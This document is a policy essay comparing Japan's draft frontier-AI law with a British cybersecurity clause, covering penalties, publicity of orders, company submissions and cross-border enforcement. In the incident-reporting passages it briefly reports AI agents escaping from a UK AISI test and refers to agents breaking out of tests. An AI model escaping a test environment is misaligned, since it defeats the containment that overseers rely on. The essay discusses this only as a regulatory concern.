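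But they would first need to know there was something to ask about. The developer would have to report only after serious harm, so the government might never learn of a model that escaped from a test and hurt nobody unless the developer chose to disclose it publicly.

Indirect penalties also solve a problem that Japanese officials raised in 2025, when they argued that any rule with penalties has to be precise. Nobody can yet write a precise general standard for safe frontier models, but an order can specify what one company must change in one product. The law can then stay general, and the company still knows what it has to do before it risks punishment.

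Because this process takes time, a developer can sell a model with weak safeguards, wait for the recommendation and comply then, without paying anything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. If the government took three months to go from asking a question to issuing an order, the order might concern a model that most customers had already stopped using.

### Why the order may matter more than the fine

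Faisal puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term at one year. These figures are provisional, since Jiji Press and Kyodo gave none in their reports on the same outline. Even if Faisal is right, the fine is tiny for a frontier developer. It would equal about five hours of delay in the earlier worked example, where delay cost the company $20 million a week.

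The condition *c ≤ b + p × s* shows what an order could add. Suppose the government wants a developer to install a safeguard that would cost it $40 million in lost sales. As before, the developer would gain $10 million from having a better product, and would lose $100 million in customers and staff if people learned that it had refused. Without an order, the chance of their learning this is one in five. (All these figures are invented except the fine, which the table treats as certain once the developer disobeys an order.)

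| Situation | Chance that the public learns of the refusal | *b + p × s*, including any fine ($ million) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 0.2 | 30.0 | Refuses |
| Secret order with a fine | 0.2 | 30.6 | Refuses |
| Public order without a fine | 1 | 110.0 | Installs the safeguard |
| Public order with a fine | 1 | 110.6 | Installs the safeguard |

The fine adds $0.6 million to the right-hand side, and publicity adds $80 million. A secret order would work only if the fine were about 16 times as large.

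This result depends heavily on whether customers and staff would care. Some might side with the developer, especially if they thought the order was foolish. But a Japanese bank or ministry would find it hard to keep buying from a developer that was openly defying the Japanese government. After an order, the developer also could no longer claim that it had misunderstood a vague guideline.

So it matters a great deal whether the government publishes its orders. Faisal reports that under the new bill the government could name companies that failed to follow recommendations or orders, inspect their premises and punish false reports. If the final bill includes the power to name companies, that power could be more effective than the fine. It would also let officials apply pressure at the recommendation stage, before they could impose any penalty.

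Managers would have to serve the prison term themselves, whereas their company could pay a fine for them. However, Japanese police could most easily arrest staff at a developer's Tokyo office, who may have no say over a model built in San Francisco.

### What the companies asked for

The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers that OpenAI's Japanese arm and Sakana AI gave the working group, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's advice matched its public support for stronger incentives.

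Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause on the grounds that one company can't justify stopping while its rivals continue. Its request for binding rules on frontier developers is consistent with that reasoning, because a rule that bound all of them would lower *c* for each. Such a rule would also suit Anthropic because it already publishes a framework and risk reports, and its competitors would have to catch up.

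Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing rules on reporting cyber incidents and to cover only cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every business, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it published its model's weights.

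Google reasonably objects to duplicate reports, because a developer that has to describe the same break-in to several agencies on different forms has less time to repair the damage. But limiting reports to actual damage in Japan would exclude the most useful warnings. The agents that escaped from UK AISI's test in July did no known harm outside it, and under Google's rule a similar escape would not need reporting even if it happened in Tokyo. Japanese officials would learn of the weakness only when somebody exploited it.

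A duty before release might also have affected Google more than most, given its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, was mainly concerned about fairness between domestic and foreign firms. It argued that if the rules did not cover services that foreign companies supply from servers abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. It wanted the system to work the same way wherever a company was located. It also asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to avoid making companies hand over trade secrets.

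The working group accepted much of this. Its outline includes foreign services, protection for secrets, consistency with foreign law and less duplication. The group did not adopt a requirement for approval before release, which Google would have disliked most, or the risk reports every six months that Anthropic suggested.

The same duties may be easier to enforce against SB Intuitions than against OpenAI. Officials can visit SB Intuitions' offices and question the engineers who trained its models, but OpenAI's Tokyo office may not have anyone who trained OpenAI's models.

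### Could either government stop a release?

The two drafts are at different stages, so the comparison is necessarily uneven.

| | Japan's outline | Britain's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Providers of highly capable AI that people in Japan use to a certain extent | AI companies anywhere in the world, with details to follow |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as biological ones, unexpected behaviour by AI | Cyber threats involving AI |
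| What leads to a penalty | Refusing to report or disobeying an order | Not yet settled |
| Approval before release | None | Not yet settled |
| Enforcement abroad | Easiest through a developer's Japanese branch | Worldwide in principle |

Neither government has so far proposed that AI models, like medicines, should need approval before a company can sell them. Japan might be able to order a company to fix a model already on sale, and perhaps to suspend it until the fix is ready, though the outline mentions only orders about safety measures. Such an order could protect people from a chatbot with weak filters, but it wouldn't help once someone had copied the model's weights, because the government can't order every owner of a copy to delete it.

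Japan's domestic-use condition creates a further gap. Hardly anyone in Japan could have used Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. A model like that could fall outside the Japanese rules because its developer considered it too dangerous to sell, even though someone who stole it could use it to attack Japanese hospitals.

The law's reach would depend heavily on whether it applied to models or to companies. Faisal reports that the government would designate companies according to their number of users and the performance of their products. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic could have duties that covered each new model even before its release. This would be a much better design than covering each model only after it had attracted enough Japanese users.

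Models with published weights are even harder to regulate. Faisal names DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, among the companies that could be covered. The Japanese government could regulate DeepSeek's own chatbot as a service. But a Japanese company can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own computers, and then DeepSeek provides no service that officials could order it to change. The outline defines a provider as someone who supplies an information-processing service using AI, so the duty might fall on the Japanese company, or on nobody if the company used the model only internally. Google's request that the rules apply to open models therefore makes sense, whatever its commercial motives.

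To enforce these powers abroad, both governments would rely mostly on developers wanting to keep doing business in their countries. Kyodo reported in November that if Japan included American developers, it would have to work out how to protect Japanese users effectively. Japan could fine a local branch, tell ministries to stop buying the product or, in an extreme case, try to block the service.

Britain also has Google DeepMind's head office in London, which puts a frontier developer's staff and managers within its jurisdiction, an advantage Japan lacks. But a harsh British rule could encourage the company to move some of its work elsewhere.

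### Failure, or preparation for law?

Ministers in both countries now have reasons to present the drafts as the next stage of a plan. Some evidence supports this view, especially in Japan. Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review the Act as circumstances change and to act if necessary. The working group's review follows from that requirement. The government had also set itself a rule in 2025 that it would legislate where it could not expect voluntary efforts to solve a problem, and it was now applying that rule to a small group of severe risks.

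Soft law also produced things that a British regulator would need, namely UK AISI's tests and experienced staff.

But the preparation did not settle which models are dangerous enough to regulate, which was the most important thing to learn if soft law was meant as a period of learning. After two and a half years of guidelines and several rounds of consultation, Japan still has no threshold. Britain has had a testing institute since 2023 but still has to set out the details in regulations.

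The refusals to cooperate under Article 16 are less clear evidence of failure than they seem, because they don't show that the companies Japan now wants to regulate were unwilling. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave evidence to the working group. A stronger argument for binding these companies is that Japan would have no remedy if they refused, and their models could do far more damage than in 2025.

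In Britain, voluntary access failed largely because of pressure from Washington, which a binding British law would not remove.

Waiting had one benefit for lawmakers. A British act written in 2024 might have relied on a computing threshold and barely covered agents that break out of their tests, because few such cases had happened. But ministers could have updated the act through regulations, as they now propose to do with the cybersecurity clause. In the meantime, Britain would have had a legal right to ask for the models it failed to receive in September 2026.
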